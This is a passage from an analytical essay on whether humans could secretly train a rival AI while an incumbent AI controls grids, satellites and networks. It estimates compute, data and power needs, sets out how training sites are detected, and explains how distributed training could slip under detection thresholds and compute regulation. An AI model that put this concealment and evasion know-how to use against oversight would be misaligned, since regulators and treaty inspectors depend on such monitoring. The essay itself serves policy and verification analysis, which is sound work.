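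A group that started from an open-weight model would save years of computing, but it would also take on whatever was wrong with the original. No known method can prove that downloaded weights are free of bad aims or deliberately planted faults.

### Could a much better method run on modest hardware?

These figures all assume that the project would train roughly the kind of model that companies train today. Some researchers expect someone to find a fundamentally more efficient way of learning, which would make 10,000 chips unnecessary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that if researchers can keep sharing ideas freely, they will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. He cited the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes as someone who agrees, and said that large computers are basically useless for the kind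 of work Byrnes does and will remain so for a few decades.

Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to discover such a method. He gave no source for the figure. *AI 2040* is closer to his view. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the *AI 2040* team's calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The post also warns that AI which needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university department's hardware, and that agreements that rely on tracking chips would then stop working.

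People who think a rival AI could be built with much less compute usually point to the human brain. Estimates of its computing speed span several powers of ten, and a common middle value is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, which the example site could match in two days. Brains also learn from far less text than AI models do, so there must be a much more efficient method than today's. But evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn, and nobody knows how to copy the result. Forecasts based on the comparison have also varied. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040, and that a more detailed report by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 gave a median of 2050.

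The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provides evidence for both sides. Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, so a small group with modest hardware can make a major discovery. But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the transformer's advantage over an older design grows with the amount of compute. Starting from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, they could trace less than a hundredfold to improvements they had tested at small scale or found in earlier studies. Much of the remainder came from the move to transformers. Because yearly gains multiply, shares of the progress should be compared using logarithms, and by that measure at least half of it depended on scale.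 This supports the second commenter's general claim but doesn't confirm his 90% figure.

The small models that run on one graphics card show that a capable AI can now run on little hardware. They are weaker evidence that a rival could be built with little hardware, because companies with large clusters trained them, often on text that bigger models had written.

None of this rules out the new kind of model Byrnes predicts, because the measurements cover improvements to existing kinds. But a hidden project would be unwise to depend on finding one. The incumbent could look for the same method with far more machines, and would gain more from it if it worked better with more compute. The incumbent could also ban the publication of AI research, which the first commenter recommends to governments as a way to slow progress. Still, a method that ran on a few dozen chips would be the best outcome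 for people in hiding, because the incumbent could no longer find rivals by looking for large sites.

### Data

Training text is much easier to store than chips. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. By a common approximation, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of just under 10²⁵.

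At one byte per character, 15 trillion tokens fill about 60 terabytes, or two large hard drives. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the world's supply of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, which would fit on about 40 drives that weigh less than 30 kilograms in all and need no power to store it. The finished weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. By contrast, servers for 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes without racks, cables or cooling.

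Such a collection holds web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and forum discussions, enough to teach a model language and most published knowledge. A counter-AI trained on it would know nothing about software, laws or weapons the incumbent introduced after the collection was copied. That gap would hardly matter for mathematics but could be fatal in cyber defence. Newer material would have to come from the incumbent's networks, where the incumbent might have altered it.

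Human feedback is scarcer than text but may not be a serious obstacle. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI hired only about 40 reviewers for InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, and a hidden team could do that much itself. But OpenAI now also has around a billion users, whose questions and complaints expose failures that its staff would not think to look for. A few hundred people who live together and share one purpose would miss many of those failures. Their feedback would also give the model a narrow idea of what humanity wants, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to serve everyone.

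The project could replace some of this with artificial data and automatic checks. A computer can verify a mathematical proof or test whether a program works, so a model can practise both without people or an outside connection. This takes up chips that the site could otherwise use for training, and it works only where a machine can recognise a right answer. There is no such check for persuading officials, running a power grid or predicting an opponent. The builders could practise for an open contest against older open-weight models or copies of their own model, but neither would behave like the incumbent.

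## Heat, power and construction: how large training sites are found

The example site of 10,000 H100e could store its training text on a few dozen hard drives, but it would also need a building, a large supply of electricity and a way to remove heat. These leave physical traces that an incumbent could detect without reading any messages. How easily it could detect them depends mostly on the size of the site.

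### Electricity

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, and the processors, power supplies and network switches around it use roughly as much again. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts (MW) for the accelerators alone and about 150 MW with the other equipment. Together with the earlier estimate of 130 MW, this implies that the example site's computers would draw 13 to 15 MW. Cooling and other building equipment typically add about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the whole site would draw 17 to 20 MW.

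A site's power draw also depends on its chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre whose computers use an estimated 170 MW to provide 81,000 H100e, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e. At these rates, the computers of a 10,000-H100e site would draw about 21 MW with Huawei's chips and 8 MW with those at Colossus 2, so people who had to use older or less efficient chips would be easier to find. But chips are becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, so a search that finds every site above 10 MW would allow larger hidden projects each year.

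Training also uses power at an unusually steady rate. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a large training run can last for months, with each server drawing on average 70% to 80% of its rated maximum. Most shops and offices use much less power at night, so an electricity company can pick out a customer whose demand hardly changes. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

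The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (70% confidence interval), which probably misses some private and Chinese sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 500, but it uses the same 2023 study, so it is not independent evidence. Even if factories and mines made the list ten times longer, an incumbent would have only about 13,000 places to check. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, the list would include 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses with similar power demand.

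Treaty inspectors could use these records only if the electricity companies cooperated. An incumbent that ran the power grid would already have them.

### Power swings during training

Each chip in a training run calculates its share of an update to the model, then waits while all the chips exchange results. Because the chips do this in step, the whole site's power demand falls while they wait and rises when they start again. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes short dips during these exchanges, cycles of intense work and brief idleness, and long square waves. Faster ripples of 5 to 30 cycles a second can appear on top of these slower patterns.

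Few other customers behave like this, the main exceptions being steel mills. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) recounts that an official at the Texas grid reliability body compared AI data centres to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". A steady average power draw with rapid swings might therefore distinguish a training site from a cold store.

These swings could also reach far beyond the site. The generators on a large grid naturally swing slightly against one another at certain frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make the swings grow, as well-timed pushes do on a playground swing. But *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) is about data centres that draw gigawatts, and *Forced Oscillations* uses modelled swings for lack of real-world data.

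The example site would have a much smaller effect. Its accelerators draw about 7 MW, so demand would fall by 3.5 MW if they all dropped to half power. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line led data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to their own backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW, more than 400 times as much. A change of 3.5 MW would be barely measurable across the whole grid, but equipment on the same local line would probably detect it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* warns that swings across a whole cluster can reduce the quality of the power that reaches nearby hospitals and homes. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the smallest site that a grid operator could recognise in this way.

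*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how several data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after the same fault. After a similar fault, a grid operator could check which customers stopped drawing power from the grid, and a supposed warehouse among them would look odd.

### Heat, cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the computers at the example site would give off at least 13 MW of it. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 10,000 H100e fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That works out at 6.5 kilowatts per square metre of ground, more than six times the intensity of midday sunlight. Fans and pumps carry most of this heat away, so the cooling equipment is easier to detect than the roof.

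A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower that removed all 13 MW this way would use

13 million watts ÷ 2.4 million joules per kilogram ≈ 5.4 kilograms a second,

or about 470,000 litres a day. This is roughly what 3,000 people use at 150 litres each. A water company would notice such a customer, though food factories also use a lot of water. Air-cooled chillers need very little water but have large fans that show up on satellite images.

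Cooling equipment looks more ordinary as a site gets smaller. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres would be suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100e would more likely use air-cooled chillers, as many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets do. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

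The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was small, and none of its sites was deliberately hidden.

Other evidence suggests that a 10 MW limit may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google data centre in Omaha with seven cooling towers and an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. One such tower could cool the example site twice over. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. It expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

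Thermal cameras measure heat directly. HotSat-2, the second thermal satellite from the company SatVu, launched in March 2026 and takes images with pixels 3.5 metres wide. The example site's building would cover about 160 of these pixels, and a 12-metre container would cover two or three. On the older Landsat satellites, whose thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, the building would fill only a fifth of one pixel. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show when a data centre's cooling systems start. That claim is marketing for investors who already know where the building is. Finding an unknown site would be harder, because bakeries and foundries also give off heat.

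SatVu hopes that a future group of satellites will pass over the same place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Repeated images would help more than a single sharp one, because a training site stays hot at night and at weekends.

### Construction, grid connections and fibre

Construction is often the most visible stage. Workers clear land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and install cooling and electrical equipment. Even free satellite images, with pixels about 10 metres wide, can show land clearing and new buildings. Images of a hall's foundations sometimes show where the rows of computers will stand, though later images may not show the inside of the finished hall.

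The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months for most data centres. At Huawei's Horinger site, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

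A large site also needs a connection to the grid. A substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power, usually looks from above like a grey lot with transformers and metal frames, though in China and the Gulf it may stand inside a building. The connection also leaves written records, because the electricity company has to plan for the load. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published an image with two of the substations marked. The smaller one already existed and could supply 8 MW, so a site with a few thousand chips might connect to an ordinary local substation without new construction.

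Some data centres generate their own power, which removes the grid connection but adds turbines, exhaust stacks and fuel deliveries. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Fibre-optic cable is much harder to see, because the light stays inside the glass and a satellite cannot detect the cable once it is buried. The digging, permits and contracts leave traces, but so do millions of ordinary broadband connections. Epoch AI finds that many new American sites cluster near power infrastructure and fibre networks, so a searcher knows where commercial data centres are likely to be. A training site that exchanged nothing with the outside world would not need to be in one of these clusters.

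Copper links between chips work over about three metres, and common optical links over about 50 metres. A large training cluster therefore has to be compact, which concentrates its heat in one place. Developers who split training across distant sites need other methods, which the next section describes.

### Radio emissions and noise

All electronic equipment gives off some radio waves, and transformers produce magnetic fields that alternate 50 or 60 times a second. In open space, a radio signal falls to a hundredth of its strength when the distance grows tenfold, so a receiver near the building would have a far better chance of detecting the site than a satellite hundreds of kilometres up. In a city, though, the receiver would also pick up signals from other equipment nearby.

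*How to Catch a GPU* covers signals intelligence only in general terms and doesn't estimate its range or the smallest site it could detect. According to the paper, concealment can suppress the signatures. Claims that an incumbent could recognise a training site by its radio emissions are therefore guesses, at least from public evidence. Aircraft and drones might help by carrying sensors close to a suspected building, and an incumbent could fly them there without the permission that treaty inspectors would need.

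Noise is also hard to detect from far away. The fans and transformers at large data centres hum loudly enough that neighbours complain, but supermarkets and factories hum too. Sound travels much further in water than in air.

### How the traces fade with size

The table combines the estimates above. The entries on power swings are inferred from the size of the load, since nobody has published detection limits for such swings.

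| Trace | 100 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 0.13–0.15 MW | 1.3–1.5 MW | 13–15 MW | 130–150 MW |
| Customers with similar or greater demand | Millions of businesses | 1,300 to 30,000 data centres, plus factories and hospitals | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus mines and heavy industry | Few of any kind |
| Power swings | Probably lost in local noise | Perhaps visible on the local line | Probably visible on the local line | Visible at the substation, perhaps further |
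| Cooling equipment | Common air-conditioning units | Chillers like a hospital's | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Rows of towers or chillers |
| Building | A 12-metre container | A small or medium commercial building | About 2,000 m² | A large campus |
| Satellite images | Nothing distinctive | Probably missed | Mostly detectable if not hidden | Detectable, and difficult to hide |
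| Radio emissions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For most traces, the largest change comes as a site shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e. A smaller site gives off less heat, and many more ordinary buildings resemble it.

### How researchers track sites today

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to track AI data centres. By late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined power capacity, including cooling, of 20.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. Its staff first collect news reports, company announcements, social media posts and entries in other databases. They then check satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

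To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures the fans. A formula based on hundreds of commercial products then converts this into cooling capacity. For the Omaha data centre, the result almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. It made a larger error at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

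Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI took blurred colours over moving fans, water vapour above cooling towers and parked cars as signs that the site was running. It concluded that one building was not yet working at full capacity because a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Small sites account for some of the rest, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest ones and acknowledges that it could be missing many data centres below 100 MW. The 46% is not a detection rate for hidden sites, because Epoch AI finds most of its sites through what others have written about them, and a secret project would try to prevent such reports.

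The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that also analyses images of nuclear facilities, tested satellite images on two known data centres, Colossus and a 100 MW site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures at the Ajman site were complete, but an image taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Satellite images can therefore expose a false claim about a site if the analyst knows where it is.

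The study, by a trained image analyst, concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to identifying unknown data centres, and that smaller ones may look like any other commercial building. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the start of the project, showed only storage units and two fenced construction yards. The images also could not show which chips were inside or what the chips were doing. Cloud can block the view, and facilities beside a data centre may have nothing to do with it.

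A small clue can make the search much easier. Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests that building permits and water records can provide such clues.

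Cost would not stop an incumbent AI from photographing all the world's land by satellite. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one set covering all 149 million square kilometres would cost about $2.2 billion, though the images would not be very sharp. An AI that controlled the satellites would not have to pay for the images. The incumbent would still need a reliable way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and the Federation regards such methods as largely conceptual so far.

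### Underwater and underground sites

Placing computers under the sea would remove the cooling towers and hide the building. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers underwater in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. *Underwater Data Centers* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser) examines whether a state could use such capsules to hide 100,000 H100e from treaty inspectors, and estimates that it would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly two to nine hectares of seabed.

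Thermal detection turned out to be weak. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable areas, so a satellite would have trouble recognising a smaller change. The researchers calculated how fast the water would have to flow to keep the warming to 0.3 °C. In the most extreme case they assumed 200 MW of heat, a cluster 100 metres wide and mixing to a depth of 10 metres. Each cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per degree, so the speed is

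200 million ÷ (4 million × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres a second.

Coastal currents are usually faster than this. In nearly still water, however, the estimated warming is 0.7 °C or more, which a satellite might detect. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a Korean nuclear power station, but that station had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at the surface.

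Underwater microphones would do slightly better. The capsules' transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 cycles a second, and the researchers estimate that a sensor could hear a cluster of this size from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. Under their formula for how sound spreads in shallow water, a cluster a tenth as large would be audible from only about 1 to 4 kilometres. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so somebody would have to inspect the source with sonar or an underwater vehicle. The range estimates are rough because the hum could be about 15 decibels louder or quieter than assumed.

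Construction would be far easier to detect. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster needs. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can spot ships that turn their transponders off. The steel capsules would come from a few large shipyards, which analysts already monitor by satellite.

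The site would then need frequent repairs. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many repairs to the network between chips require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Underwater, this would mean regular visits by ships or many spare connections. Teague and colleagues conclude that a wealthy state could probably overcome these obstacles, but that this would be a comparatively unlikely way to break a treaty. A small group of people under an incumbent would not have the ships or shipyards, which under Incumbent 3 would belong to the machines.

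The researchers consider underground sites easier to maintain, and think ordinary industrial buildings are the easiest option of all because their construction attracts little attention. Both might be easier to detect than an underwater site once they were running. The study compares the options only briefly and ranks them by judged difficulty. It does not estimate how often a search would find them.

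An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the rock's temperature falls by one degree per metre, a square metre of typical rock carries away only about three watts. The example site would need more than four square kilometres of tunnel wall to lose 13 MW this way. Air or water would have to remove the heat instead, and a thermal camera might detect where it came out. Digging the site also produces spoil and truck traffic and uses power. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips, because each cluster would use only about 6 MW. It therefore recommends that treaty inspectors concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

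## Training across many small sites

The example site of 10,000 H100e would be less conspicuous if the builders spread its chips over many buildings. The chips would then have to train one model together over long distances, which is very difficult with the usual training method.

### Why developers normally train in one place

Developers usually divide training by data, a method called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the next batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a set of numbers that describes how the weights should change to predict that text better. The groups average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, and a large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

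Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows what this would mean over home internet connections, which can typically upload about 60 million bits a second. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years.

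Large companies can avoid this problem by laying their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Companies seem to be moving towards such networks. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes an analyst who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres by fibre.

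Epoch AI's design requires a private cable with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic one, which a hidden project could hardly order. The project would have to use ordinary internet connections, as volunteers do when they pool their computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a training run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" when there is no central coordinator, as in these volunteer runs. A secret project would probably be distributed, but with connections as slow as the volunteers'.

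### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for long periods and exchange updates only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). One round goes as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
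2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, from about 30 to several hundred, using the fast links inside its building.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference records everything it learned in the round.
4. The sites compress their differences and send them to each other or to a central server.
5. The sites or the server average the differences and use the result to update the shared weights. Most versions also carry over part of the previous round's change, which is called momentum.
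6. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated weights and begins the next round.

In symbols, let *θ* be the shared weights at the start of a round, *θₘ* the weights at site *m* at the end of it, and *M* the number of sites. The average difference is

Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*),

and without momentum the new shared weights are *θ* − *η*Δ, where *η* sets the size of the change. The method treats Δ as if it were a gradient, although it generally isn't one. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, acknowledge that this has no complete theoretical justification, so the case for DiLoCo rests mostly on experiments. In the original one, eight groups of chips did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

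Compression saves much more. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each site's difference into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of about 146. Sites also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which makes the total reduction roughly 4,400-fold. Each site recorded what it left out and added most of it to the next round's difference, so little was permanently lost.

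### Why quality falls as sites multiply

During a round, the copies drift apart because each learns from different text, and some of their changes cancel out in the average. Longer rounds increase the drift, and more sites make the loss worse.

Charles and colleagues measured this on models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, using rounds of 30 steps. They compared loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. With eight sites, the smallest model's loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training. At 2.4 billion weights the gap was 1.1%, and with two sites the model did slightly better than with ordinary training. Larger models therefore seem to tolerate training across separate sites better.

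Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a project would need 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. This estimate extrapolates a long way from experiments with eight sites.

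Other teams' results vary. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the original experiment with eight workers and a model of 150 million weights. Its run caught up with ordinary training only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas the original caught up and overtook it at around 64,000. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion weights. In this version, a central synchroniser combines whatever updates have arrived, so no group has to wait for the others.

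The decoupled method would suit a project with old, mixed or unreliable hardware. The Google team combined two generations of chips, with the slowest groups running 18% slower than the fastest, and lost no quality. They also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The decoupled method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could adapt to failures.

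### The largest models trained this way

The table compares Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a single cluster, with three models trained over the internet. The compute figures are based on roughly six operations per weight per token. The test scores come from Lidin and colleagues and are for MMLU, a set of four-option questions on which guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to Grok 4 | MMLU score |
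|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 1/600 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works at a useful scale. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least one server of eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. The model scored higher than Llama 2 70B on some tests and lower on others, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data. The example site could have done the same computation in less than two days.

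Its claim to be the largest is disputed. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells blockchain services for AI, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025. It said it was starting to train the model again and would publish the weights and test results when it finished. The number of weights is a poor measure of scale, because compute also depends on how much text the model learned from. In June 2026 the company Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-weight model on thousands of mixed graphics chips, including those in gaming computers, according to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer by an investor in the field.

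Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because computers can generate practice attempts separately and send back only the results. INTELLECT-2 was made by further training an existing 32-billion-weight model on more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues point to benchmark results in which it seems to do worse than the original model, though distributed training might not be the cause.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will contribute enough chips for this and does not expect it to happen this decade. Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' home computers, could have performed about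 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, as much as GPT-4's training. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth roughly $30 billion, which would pay for a site capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

A secret project could not grow the way Folding@home and Bitcoin did, by inviting everyone to join, because an incumbent could join too. The Covenant-72B run scored each participant's updates, which helped to keep out cheats and limited the damage any one of them could do. But scoring did not stop participants from observing the run, since each one downloaded the others' updates and held a full copy of the model.

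### Smaller traces, but more of them

Splitting a project makes each site harder to find but gives the incumbent more sites to find. Suppose a single large site has a 40% chance of being found each year, known as its detection hazard. Ten smaller sites might each have a hazard of 5%. If searchers find sites independently and one discovery exposes the whole project, the combined hazard is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

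Splitting the project ten ways therefore helps only if each small site is less than one-eighth as likely to be found as the large one. Heat and cooling traces fade below 10 MW, which suggests that small sites could be this much harder to find by satellite, but other traces do not shrink in the same way. Every site needs a lease, power and internet connections, and someone to repair the machines. Epoch AI lists similar drawbacks for companies, such as extra permits, more points of failure and a need for skilled workers in many places.

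The assumption that one discovery exposes everything is severe but realistic for DiLoCo. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, so an incumbent that captured one could study the counter-AI's weights for weaknesses. The site's connections would also lead to the others. Google's decoupled method would let the remaining sites keep training, but its synchroniser exchanges data with all of them, so finding it would reveal the entire network.

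Other designs give each site only part of the model. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, split a small text model into three blocks that computers can train separately. The model's loss was 1.36, close to the roughly 1.32 of an ordinary model of the same kind. In simulations with slow connections, quality was almost unaffected when 86% of updates arrived in time but fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did. The models were tiny, and Toth and Oprisa are promoting their own company's system, so these results are weak evidence about training a large model.

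Network traffic is probably the greatest danger. With the compression Lidin and colleagues describe, each participant in the Covenant-72B run would have uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or roughly 130 gigabytes a day, and downloaded up to 19 times as much. A home broadband connection typically carries less than a terabyte a month. Encryption would hide the content of the updates, but the network operator would still see their size, their timing and the addresses at both ends. Sites could send less by exchanging updates less often, but their copies of the model would drift further apart.

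Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators could look for split training runs by monitoring how much data groups of computers exchange and with which addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information, and they think developers could probably disguise the pattern. An incumbent that ran the networks wouldn't need anyone to share information. Participating sites also can't be air-gapped, so they are exposed to hacking. Splitting a project replaces the heat and construction that an incumbent has to look for from outside with traffic on networks it may control. Splitting would work better against a human government that controlled only some of the world's networks, or against treaty inspectors with limited access to private data.

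### Does distributed training undermine compute regulation?

AI regulators have the opposite worry about these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons governments regulate compute instead of data or algorithms: large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of equipment and power, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and governments can count the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

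Splitting a run weakens the first and last of these. A developer could rent computers from several companies so that none of them saw the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and argue that low-communication training makes it much more feasible. Published simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could train a large model on sites that each stay below proposed monitoring thresholds, though less efficiently. Software that recognises AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but Ansari reports that it does worse when a run is spread over several providers. Nobody has tested it properly against people trying to evade it.

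Kryś and colleagues also warn that a network without a central coordinator might be impossible to shut down, although no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote. People resisting an incumbent might want such a network, and the paper lists protection against concentrated power among the benefits of decentralised AI.

The main reply is that low-communication training changes where the chips are without reducing how many a project needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, and expect large companies to keep their lead because they can adopt any improvement themselves. Training across many sites also loses some quality, so a project needs more chips to get the same result. Informants remain useful too, since more sites usually mean more people who know something about the project. An incumbent with a record of every accelerator would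 notice the same number missing however many buildings they were in.

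## Getting AI chips when the other side controls the factories

Very few companies can make AI chips, so an incumbent AI could keep an almost complete record of new ones. People building a rival AI would have to make their own chips, get new ones from a supply chain the incumbent controls, or use chips that already exist.

### How companies make AI chips

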